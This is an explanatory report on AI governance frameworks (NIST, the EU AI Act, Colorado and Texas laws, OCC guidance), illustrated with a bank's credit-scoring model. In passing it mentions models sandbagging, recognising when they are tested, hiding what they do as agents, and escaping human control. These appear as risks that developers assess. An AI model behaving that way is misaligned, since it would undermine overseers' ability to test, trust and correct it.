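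Under Govern, the developer takes responsibility for any task it is much better placed to do than others in the supply chain. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model can't search the training data for dangerous material or test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer can't leave these tasks to the bank.

Under Map, the company lists the foreseeable uses and abuses of the model, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, together with effects on fundamental rights. It also sets thresholds for unacceptable risk. At this point Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's sentence about stopping when catastrophic risks are present, which gives that sentence a step to belong to. The company then checks for six factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic:

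- bias and discrimination that recur across many uses of the model;
- damage to trust in society or to democratic processes;
- failures of robustness that happen in many places at once;
- misuse with severe consequences, such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction;
- an ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways;
- loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world.

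The January 2025 version also has more on sandbagging and on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Both come under the same Map step, so the company has to consider them before relying on test results.

Under Measure, red teams interact with the model at length to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses. The company also records important risks that it can't yet measure, such as a badly specified objective. This follows from NIST's warning that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. If the company tracked only measurable risks, its records would probably cover bias in much more detail than loss of control.

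Under Manage, the company uses the results to decide whether to go ahead with each major stage or investment, including training the new model. In NIST's corresponding step, an organization determines whether a system achieves its purpose and should proceed, which a bank would normally decide about a finished product. The Berkeley group treats the decision to train as a decision about risk. The company can increase the model's size in stages, have independent auditors examine it, and release it to a few users at first. It needs a procedure for risks that nobody foresaw and a way to deactivate the system. It also reports its findings to customers, regulators and the people affected, though it may share details such as security weaknesses only with auditors.

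The listed factors about recurring bias and simultaneous failures connect the two sets of risks. In the loan example, the bank turned down 20% of the people in group B who would have repaid. If ten lenders made independent mistakes at that rate, the chance that all ten would reject a given good applicant from that group would be 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If all ten used the same model, the chance would be 20%. Each lender's fairness report would look the same in both cases. NIST notes the danger of relying on one algorithm for lending and other important decisions, but an organisation that assesses only its own application can't detect that danger.

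The profile shares some of NIST's weaknesses. It is voluntary, and the developer still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues published a retrospective test on existing models, but a test by a framework's own writers can show only that someone can apply it, not that it prevents harm. They also list AI agents, the systems most relevant to active loss of control, as a subject for later versions.

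Newer academic surveys make control part of the definition of trustworthiness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, lists alignment and human oversight together as one of five dimensions of trust in agents. Pu and colleagues make "transparency and controllability" one of four themes for self-improving systems, which requires that people be able to understand, trace and correct the changes a system makes to itself.

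This goes beyond the HLEG's stop button, because the button must also keep working after the system has changed itself. There is little evidence yet on how to achieve this. In the studies that Pu and colleagues reviewed, researchers testing revised methods of self-improvement looked more at gains in ability than at whether the system kept to its constraints and people could still intervene.

### One framework or two

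Much of the case for joining the two sets of risks comes from critics of the safety field. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Raji and Dobbe compared the vocabulary of the original 2016 paper with real incidents. They found that it captured many of the technical problems but needed to include more about the people and organisations around a system. An accident is by definition a departure from what the designer intended. For example, if a bank intends to lend only in the districts where it has always lent, a model that rejects applicants from everywhere else does not count as an accident.

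In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticised the growing identification of AI safety with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. They argued that this framing could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extreme scenarios against safety measures in general. Their review of mostly peer-reviewed research found extensive work on practical problems in existing systems, including robustness and interpretability. Such a review can show that AI safety and trustworthy AI already overlap in their methods, but not how likely the extreme scenarios are.

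A harsher criticism is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this argument in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. A *Nature* editorial that June was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

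Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, at least over the short time a survey covers.

The experiment doesn't cover settings where time or staff limit attention, such as a parliamentary committee or a company's testing team. The documents in the table offer a little evidence on this, and it is mixed. NIST added weapons and cyberattacks to its list in 2024 and kept bias and privacy. The International AI Safety Report had sections on bias and privacy in January 2025 but not in 2026, when it concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* includes alignment among its five dimensions but not fairness. There may be good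 reasons for that omission, but it is what the critics would have predicted.

People on the safety side also object that a joint framework dilutes the urgent risks in one long list. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an MIT repository that combines 65 earlier classifications and holds 1,612 risks. A manager with such a list could report good progress by dealing with the thousand easiest risks. NIST warns that treating all risks alike wastes scarce resources, and wants the highest risks to get the most urgent attention.

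Dilution seems to be more a problem of procedure than of scope. Barrett and colleagues address it by marking a minimum set of steps, and Microsoft by running a separate process for its most capable models. The number of documents matters less than whether a severe risk or a bad result on bias can stop a release on its own, however well the system does on everything else. A joint framework would also need to specify who must assess which risks. The bank could then skip the assessment of pathogen risks and concentrate on risks to its borrowers, while the company that built the underlying model would have to assess both.

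## From the seven requirements to the EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so lenders will have to test, document and supervise the systems they use for it. Many of these duties resemble the HLEG's seven requirements, and the Act refers to the group's guidelines, but part of its text comes from another source.

### Four steps from guidelines to law

The HLEG published its guidelines as voluntary advice in April 2019. The Commission returned to them in its February 2020 white paper, *On Artificial Intelligence*. Feedback from the organisations that had tried out the assessment list showed that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability or human oversight. Taking the guidelines into account, the Commission suggested that rules for high-risk AI could cover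 five general subjects: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight.

The Commission proposed the law itself in April 2021. The five subjects became articles, and a new article on risk management came before them. In the memorandum attached to the proposal, the Commission wrote that the requirements derived from the HLEG's guidelines. This is the most direct evidence of the guidelines' influence, because the Commission drafted the proposal. But the Commission was also arguing that careful companies already did most of what it proposed, so it had a reason to stress how familiar the requirements were.

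Parliament wanted to go further, and the negotiating position it endorsed on 14 June 2023 included an article that would have asked everyone who develops or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow six principles, the HLEG's requirements minus accountability. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal that December, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to europeansources.info. The final Act does not include the article on principles.

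The seven principles ended up in a recital, one of the numbered passages at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose but create no duties. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, refers to the 2019 guidelines, describes the principles as non-binding and encourages developers to apply them "when possible". It lists all seven and explains each except accountability. That omission is probably left over from Parliament's article.

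The guidelines also appear in the European Commission's *Recital 7*. There, the rules for high-risk systems "should be consistent with" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but need only "take into account" the guidelines and a declaration on digital rights. The articles that set the requirements for these systems don't mention the guidelines.

### What became binding

The table matches the HLEG's requirements with the articles that cover similar topics. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses such a system.

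| HLEG requirement | Duties for high-risk systems | What the Act leaves voluntary or to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand, overrule and stop the system (Article 14) | – |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | – |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable, well-managed data (10) | Privacy itself, mostly a matter for data protection law |
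| Transparency | Documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for deployers (13) | – |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (10); accessibility (16) | Diverse teams, and a say for the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No article of its own | Energy use and most wider effects on society |
| Accountability | Documentation and logs (11, 12), quality management (17), complaints to a regulator (85), fines (99) | – |

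Under *Article 95*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission and the member states encourage companies to write codes of conduct, though no company has to write or join one. The codes can cover the ethics guidelines, energy-efficient design, inclusive development teams and the protection of vulnerable people. They are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress.

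Environmental well-being therefore lost the most when the seven requirements were translated into law. Technical standards may restore a little of what was lost, since the Act provides for standards on the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use. SDIA, an alliance concerned with sustainable digital infrastructure, points out that the Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, many months before legislators finished the Act.

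### The loan model under the Act

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside body to check the product. It can also fall within one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Credit scoring is on that list because it determines who can get money, and often housing, electricity or a phone contract, and because it can repeat old patterns of discrimination. These reasons are in recital 58, which is printed beside the articles in *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of this part of the Act.

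Listed systems can be exempt if they do only minor or preparatory work, such as sorting documents. The loan model is not exempt because it profiles people, and systems that do so never qualify. If the bank builds the model itself, the bank is both provider and deployer.

The bank starts with risk management. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, it identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keeps the analysis up to date for as long as it uses the model. It then reduces the risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". It must also consider how its measures interact. If it adds noise to the training data to protect privacy, for example, it has to consider how the noise affects a small group. It only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through the model's design or by giving users information.

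The bank has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, so it cannot calculate a dozen fairness metrics and then report whichever looks best. But the bank still chooses the metric. If it had set a limit only on the difference in precision, it could turn down good applicants in group B far more often than those in group A and pass its own test. A court might still find this discriminatory under other laws.

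Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the model's purpose. Data from ten years with no recession looks like a problem here. The bank also has to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them.

To check for ethnic bias, however, the bank needs to know its customers' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised this part of the Act, adding Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, share it with nobody, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.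 Deployers can now do the same, so a bank that bought its model could check it without relying on the seller. The extension does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

Before using the model, the bank also writes technical documentation showing how the model meets each requirement (Article 11). The model must log its activity automatically (Article 12). An auditor could then find out, for example, which version of the model gave an applicant a score of 540.

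The information Article 13 requires is for deployers. If the bank had bought the model, the seller would have to explain its purpose, accuracy and limits to the bank, but not to the applicants. Applicants have a separate right under Article 86, which ai-act-law.eu lists as a "right to explanation of individual decision-making". It entitles people seriously affected by a decision to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify a method, so the bank would have to decide whether a list of Shapley values is clear enough.

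For human oversight, Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the model's limits, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. As deployer, the bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum review time, but in an investigation the bank would struggle to defend giving its loan officer only forty seconds per file.

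The European Commission's *Article 15* then requires the bank to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the model's accuracy in its instructions. The bank could truthfully declare 85% accuracy and leave out the rise in defaults in the simulated recession, because Article 15 doesn't specify which metrics are relevant.

The article also puts errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity, whereas researchers use "robustness" for both. The bank must be able to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit the model's vulnerabilities. It isn't obvious that this includes a broker who splits one debt into two, since the resulting application may be truthful.

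Before using the model, the bank must also assess its effect on fundamental rights (Article 27), which most private companies don't have to do for their systems. The bank then declares that the model complies, without needing an outsider to agree. Among the listed sensitive uses, the Act currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. As with ALTAI, the bank answers questions about its own model, but under the Act a regulator can later ask for the documentation, disagree with the answers, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

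### How much the guidelines caused

The evidence that the guidelines shaped the rules for high-risk AI is mainly documentary. The Commission asked for the guidelines, tested them, cited them when it chose its five subjects in 2020, and named them as the source of the requirements in 2021. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024), an article by researchers in Dublin, describes this sequence as a "deliberate integration of ethics into the legal framework". The pilot also suggests how the guidelines influenced the rules, because it showed the Commission where existing law had gaps. The rules include separate articles on logging, transparency and human oversight.

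Article 9 draws more on product-safety law than on the guidelines. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 already described risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a device's life. It required manufacturers to reduce the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, until it was "judged acceptable". It also listed the means in order: safer design, then protective measures, then information and training. Article 9 repeats this passage nearly word for word, including the order, with "high-risk AI system" in place of "device". Risk management was also missing from the Commission's list of five, which it had drawn up with the guidelines in mind.

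Many of the rules and procedures around the requirements also come from the EU's general system for regulating products, which recital 46 refers to by name. They include declarations of conformity, outside assessment bodies, harmonised standards, the CE mark and the concept of a provider that places products on the market. The HLEG's checklist had no equivalent to these.

Shared wording can also mislead. Article 14 and the HLEG's checklist both mention a "stop" button, but EU machinery law had required emergency stops for decades, so the Act could have taken the idea from either source. Recital 27's description of the HLEG's robustness principle is closer to Article 15 than to the guidelines. The drafters seem to have summarised the guidelines in the Act's own vocabulary, which makes the guidelines and the Act look more alike than they were.

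The influence of fundamental rights on the Act is harder to separate from that of the guidelines. Fundamental rights explain much of the choice of uses on the high-risk list, and Recital 48 gives particular weight to a system's effect on Charter rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. But the HLEG based its principles on the same Charter, so we can't tell from the text alone whether a clause against discrimination reached the Act through the guidelines, independently of them, or both.

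The Dublin researchers also doubt that the Act's commitment to these rights is enough to enforce some of them, partly because of the Act's legal basis. According to the first recital in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market. The EU has clear powers to regulate trade, but its power to protect fundamental rights in place of national constitutions is more controversial.

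In their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency, and complement the product laws without duplicating them. This description was written seven years after the guidelines and doesn't prove where the requirements came from, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The guidelines probably had the most effect on which properties of AI the law covers, and product-safety law on what companies have to do about them. The Charter did much to determine which systems count as high-risk.

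Without the HLEG, the EU would very likely still have passed an AI law with articles on data, documentation and accuracy, because medical device makers already had comparable duties. The law might have had less on human oversight and logging. This is a guess that the documents can't confirm or rule out.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

A well-known criticism concerns the phrase borrowed from medical devices. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that this account of trust is too simple and that the EU is overstating what its law can do. People may distrust a system that deserves trust, or trust one that doesn't, and a certificate of acceptable risk won't necessarily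 correct either mistake.

The distinction matters for the loan model because "judged to be acceptable" doesn't specify who judges, and initially that is the bank. The 65 good applicants in group B whom the bank would turn down under equal precision might reasonably say that it has shown only that it finds the model acceptable itself.

A defender of the Act could reply that a law needs a standard regulators can check. They can check whether a company has identified a risk, reduced it and recorded its reasons, but not whether a system deserves trust in some fuller sense. Besides keeping risk acceptable, the bank must meet the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy, and applicants can complain and ask for an explanation. These protections are useful even if nobody trusts the system.

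This seems a good defence of the legal test but not of the way the EU describes it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its overview of the law, says that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". A test of residual risk can't ensure that. The criticism would be much weaker if the Commission called the Act a safety law with some rights attached, and weaker still if people like the 65 had a say in what counts as acceptable.

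### Turning "robust" into a test

Words such as "appropriate", "representative" and "acceptable" are hard for a data team to turn into code. The EU usually addresses this with a harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission asks the European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, to write. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that its system meets those requirements.

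A standard on robustness could require the bank to test the model on a simulated downturn and report default rates as well as accuracy for each group. It could also list the attacks to try and set a limit on how far a broker may move a score. Two banks with the same model would then get the same results, which neither ALTAI nor the AI RMF can guarantee.

A common threshold is harder to imagine, because the same article covers exam marking, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be alarming in another. The standards may therefore specify the method and leave the threshold to the provider. That would still be an improvement, because outsiders could compare the results. If a standard did set a threshold, a technical committee would have to decide how much unfairness or failure is acceptable, which is an unusual decision for such a committee to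 make.

The Act and machine-learning researchers also use different terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting Article 15 into practice in light of machine-learning research. It was written to help narrow this gap in terminology and to support those writing the standards. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Weak correlations between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing suggest that this will take time.

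It has already taken longer than planned. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard came out that month and that the rest are still in development. (The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models rely on a code of practice for now, which doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.)

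The first standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It concerns how a company organises its work, so the bank can't use it to check whether the loan model is robust. The bank also needs it less than most companies do, because Article 17 lets financial institutions meet most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

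### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 16 June 2026, Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, and the Council approved the delay on 29 June. The amending regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
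|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason. In the regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council blame delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The bank would have had to guess what "robust" meant, pay for tests based on its guess, and perhaps pay again when the standard arrived. In some countries it might have had no authority to ask. A large bank could cope with these problems more easily than a start-up with six employees.

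Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). On this view, the EU has postponed excessive requirements without reducing them, so companies will face the same burden in December 2027. Small and medium-sized firms did get some relief, such as simpler documentation, but Articles 9 to 15 are largely intact.

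People who want stronger protection have the opposite complaint. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a month like those in the earlier example, it turns down 40 people in group B each month who would have repaid. At group A's rate it would turn down 20, a difference of 320 people over 16 months. The Act might not have helped them, since it doesn't require equal rates, but the bank would have had to look for the problem and record what it found. Discrimination and data protection law continue to apply in the meantime. It is also uncomfortable that the people the rules were meant to protect have to wait because governments and standards bodies were late.

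Besides relaxing some rules, the amendment banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, connects the whole package to a wider debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

Legislators also made a further delay a little harder. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the robustness standard is late again, unless Parliament and the Council change the law a second time. Companies may not fully trust the new date, because the first one was postponed.

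The later date matters more because of an exemption for existing systems. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank has no such deadline. If the bank introduces its loan model in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it could avoid Articles 9 to 15 for as long as it keeps the model. It would then have a reason not to redesign a model trained on data from ten good years, even after a recession exposed its flaws.

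## NIST's framework in US federal policy and state law

The EU put its requirements for high-risk AI in the law itself, while American lawmakers have more often referred to NIST's AI RMF, which is voluntary. A government agency can adopt the framework for its own systems, a buyer can make it a term of a contract, and a legislature can give firms that follow it legal protection if something goes wrong. For a private lender, the legal protection matters most, but it has proved much less durable than it looked in 2024.

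### Fairness and safety in the federal orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, in December 2020, two years before NIST finished the AI RMF. The order set nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security, and required agencies to keep inventories of the systems they used.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, went much further and covered both civil rights and severe risks. It also gave NIST a larger role by commissioning the Generative AI Profile and telling the White House budget office to draw on the AI RMF when setting minimum practices for agencies. The rules that followed in March 2024 made something close to NIST's voluntary advice mandatory for federal agencies. An agency whose system affected people's rights had to assess its fairness and mitigate any discrimination, or stop using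 it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST's documents remained in place because a statute mandates the AI RMF and NIST had already published the profile. The Office of Management and Budget issued new rules for agencies that April.

| | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Order 13960 (2020) | No principle of its own; civil rights come under lawfulness | One of the nine principles, for agencies' own systems |
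| Order 14110 (2023) | Checks for discrimination in agencies' systems; encouragement to regulators to have lenders test underwriting models for bias | Reports to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including results of safety tests |
| Repeal (January 2025) | End of the order's civil-rights instructions | End of the reporting duty |
| Agency rules (April 2025) | Civil rights as one subject of an impact assessment | Testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" uses |

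If a federal agency used the loan model to decide who gets a government-backed loan, the 2025 rules would still require it to test the model, write an impact assessment, train staff and offer an appeal. They would no longer separately require it to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination. The rules also don't apply to the developer of a powerful model that no agency uses.

The White House has used federal contracts to promote a different idea of bias. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, directed federal agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. A chatbot could meet both requirements and still give men and women different financial advice.

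### Colorado's protection for firms that follow NIST

In 2024 Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as lending. Firms that used high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from this discrimination, run a risk management programme, and assess each system every year. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the AI RMF, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

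The same act gave firms an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. It protected a firm that "discovers and cures a violation" and "is otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, although either was enough for the programme (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). A firm could substitute another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

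The phrase "latest version" also tied the defence to any later version NIST published. If NIST removes the AI RMF's passages on diversity and equity, as the White House instructed, the terms of the defence in Colorado's anti-discrimination law would change without a vote in the state.

Now suppose the attorney general had sued the bank because its model turned down 20% of the repayers in group B and only 10% of those in group A. The gap alone would not have settled the case, since the act covered only unlawful differences in treatment or impact. If this one was unlawful, the bank would have had to prove three things:

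1. It found the problem itself, through an internal review, feedback it had encouraged, or red teaming as NIST uses the term. Learning of it from the attorney general's letter would not count.
2. It cured the violation. Say the review traced most of the gap to postcodes, and dropping them cut the rejected repayers in group B from 40 to 24 out of 200, or 12%. The act didn't define a cure, so the bank might have had to defend the remaining two points, and explain what it had done for the people it had already rejected.
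3. It otherwise complied with both documents. For ISO/IEC 42001 it could produce a certificate. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so for the AI RMF the bank would have brought its model inventory, its test results and a record of what it decided to do about them.

The third point is odd because the legislature made compliance with NIST's framework a condition without setting a threshold for it, and NIST lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue. The attorney general could argue that a bank that never compared error rates had not complied, and the bank could reply that NIST left that choice to it.

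A firm that discovered discrimination also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, so a bank preparing its defence would have had to report itself. The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, not to lawsuits that rejected applicants brought under ordinary discrimination law.

### Where the Colorado act stands

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Before the new date, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued, arguing that the act was too vague and violated free speech by requiring outputs that conform to Colorado's views, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that a duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination itself violates the constitutional guarantee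 of equal protection.

On 27 April 2026 the court temporarily barred enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. It also removes the NIST defence. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), complying with the new act is not a defence under any other law.

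On a literal reading, the 2024 act's duties took effect on 30 June 2026 and last until its replacement takes effect in January. But enforcement is barred, so no firm is likely to test the NIST defence in the weeks that remain.

The new act covers lending. From January the bank has to tell applicants that it uses the model and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain in plain language what role the model played. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the model, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the score.

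Colorado law therefore keeps its provisions on transparency and human oversight but returns fairness to general discrimination law. The legislature strengthened that law in one respect, by voiding contract terms that shield a developer or deployer from paying for its own discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation that can be fixed before suing, whether or not the firm follows NIST's framework.

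Even these duties may not be enforceable in January. The attorney general must adopt rules by then, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The court's order barring enforcement also covers replacement laws, according to the law firm Proskauer. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI could file as late as 12 January.

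### The Texas version

Texas still has a NIST-based defence. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects a defendant who discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or of another recognised framework. A defendant who discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback doesn't need to comply with a framework to use the defence.

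The generative AI profile is a strange choice for a lender, because the loan model generates no text or images. The bank would do better to cite the AI RMF itself as the other recognised framework. Texas, a conservative state, has written the profile into law even though it exists because of an order that Trump has revoked.

A lender would seldom need the defence, because Texas forbids discrimination by AI only when it is intentional. A disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule falls harder on one group, is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent, so the gap between groups A and B would not be enough. The defence might help if an audit found that one manager had deliberately marked down group B. The clause doesn't mention curing the violation, but a separate provision gives firms 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue.

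Under Texas law, a federally insured bank also counts as complying with the discrimination section as long as it follows federal and state banking law. Lenders without federal deposit insurance don't have this protection. The penalty for a violation that can't be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000.

Following NIST's framework may help companies more before a case begins. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) points out that the Texas act bans only a few intentional harms but widens the state's investigative powers. After a single online complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A lender that had worked through NIST's Map and Measure functions would have most of this on file.

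### Paperwork or a clear standard

Protections like these can reward paperwork. A bank could document its 10-point gap, record that it considered the gap acceptable, and use the file as evidence of good practice. Large firms have compliance departments that are good at producing such files.

The reply is that "reasonable care" is a frightening standard for a small firm. A lender with twelve employees can't easily guess what a court will find reasonable, and a named public document at least tells it where to start. Without one, it might avoid useful software or spend its money on lawyers. Worries about cost shaped the fight in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation there between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared the burden on companies.

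I think the reply is right about the need but overrates the AI RMF, which has 72 subcategories and no thresholds. ISO/IEC 42001 is more definite, but certification costs money. Colorado had also exempted many firms with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments, provided they didn't train the system on their own data. Small lenders that built their own models therefore most needed a clear standard.

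The paperwork objection is weaker against Colorado's defence than against Texas's, because a Colorado firm also had to find the harm and fix it. A legislature could go further and require a specific test, such as comparing error rates across groups and limiting the gap. It would then have to choose between conflicting fairness metrics, which may be one reason legislatures prefer to cite NIST.

### What federal bank examiners look for

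National banks also answer to a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 4 November 2026, its examiners received a new framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI. The table compares the framework's sixteen components with the six properties from the bank's original list.

| Property | Place in the OCC framework |
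|---|---|
| Fairness | No component; the nearest are representative data, under data governance, and compliance with existing law |
| Robustness | Testing, performance monitoring, operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Privacy | A component of its own |
| Explainability | No component; one factor in classifying a system's risk |
| Human oversight | A component of its own |
| Accountability | Governance, documentation, internal audit |

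Fairness is the clearest loss. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* reports that the OCC had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its fair-lending reviews, following another executive order. An examiner could still pursue a bank that treated group B differently on purpose, but the gap in the loan model's results would no longer be enough to raise the issue.

The framework also has no component for severe misuse, but it is fairly good on agents. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure and how much power the system is given, so a simple program that can start payments may rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Banks may limit what an agent can access and rehearse how to suspend and contain it. These measures would help with an agent that sends the wrong payments, but less with one that hides what it is doing.

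The loan model mostly falls outside this. For non-generative models, a footnote points to separate guidance on model risk, which the OCC (2026) and two other regulators updated in April.

The OCC's framework officially creates no new expectations, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a guide to what examiners may consider. Banks that know what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers, so the framework can influence their behaviour even though it isn't binding.

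Colorado's 2024 act exempted banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements, including regular audits for discrimination. Non-binding guidance could hardly have qualified, so a national bank would have had to rely on the NIST defence or some other federal rule.

### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, but the pressure had an effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the order and the lawsuit as the background to the negotiations over Colorado's rewrite. As the title indicates, the Federal Trade Commission said the changes didn't go far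 enough.

The Justice Department's equal-protection argument is much stronger against duties to mitigate discrimination than against duties to give notice or offer human review, so the new Colorado act is less vulnerable to it than the old one was.

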